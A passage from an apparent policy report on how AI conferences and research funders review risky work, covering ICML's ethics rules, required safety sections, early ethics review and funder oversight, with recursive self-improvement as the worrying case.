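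Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors have to discuss risks directly associated with their work, but speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods "need not be addressed comprehensively". This is sensible for most papers, because nobody can list everything people might do with a better training algorithm. But such uses are the main worry with recursive self-improvement, so the policy comes close to exempting authors from discussing that danger.

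### A required safety section

A conference could require every paper or workshop proposal to include a section on safety. This would at least reach researchers who, like many of those Kimberly Do interviewed, think too rarely about unintended consequences. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR don't go quite that far. NeurIPS requires a checklist that covers societal impact but no longer requires a separate section on it. ICML requires an impact statement, for which its call for papers sets no page limit. ICLR requires a statement about the use of AI tools but only recommends one about ethics. When it accepted the 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, its rules did not require workshop proposals to address danger.

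Many authors might treat such a section as a formality, like those who answered the 2020 NeurIPS requirement by calling their work too theoretical. The 153 ICLR papers with mainly new wording also show how easily people can change what they write without changing what they do. A section would be more useful if authors had to state something reviewers could check, such as which result would make them stop, or who else could reproduce the method and at what cost.

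Any such section can do only so much, because researchers have usually finished their experiments by the time they submit. Nishi and colleagues therefore suggest an ethics review before the full paper. They also want researchers to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flags, so that new reviewers don't miss a known problem by chance. Both changes would make it harder to get around a first objection, but neither has been tested in practice.

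### Employers and funders

The organisation that pays for a project can stop it before work begins. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford University set up ethics reviews to help decide which projects to approve, and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. In biology, three British funders (the BBSRC, the MRC and the Wellcome Trust) issued a joint policy in 2005 on managing the risk that people would misuse research they funded.

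Much less is known about how funders' decisions have worked than about conference review. We don't know how many dangerous AI projects funders have turned down, or how many of those found money elsewhere. A funder has more power over a university group that needs its grant than over a company with many possible backers. If ten investors judged a harmful project independently, with errors like those of the researchers in the example, there would be an 82 per cent chance that at least one would want to fund it.
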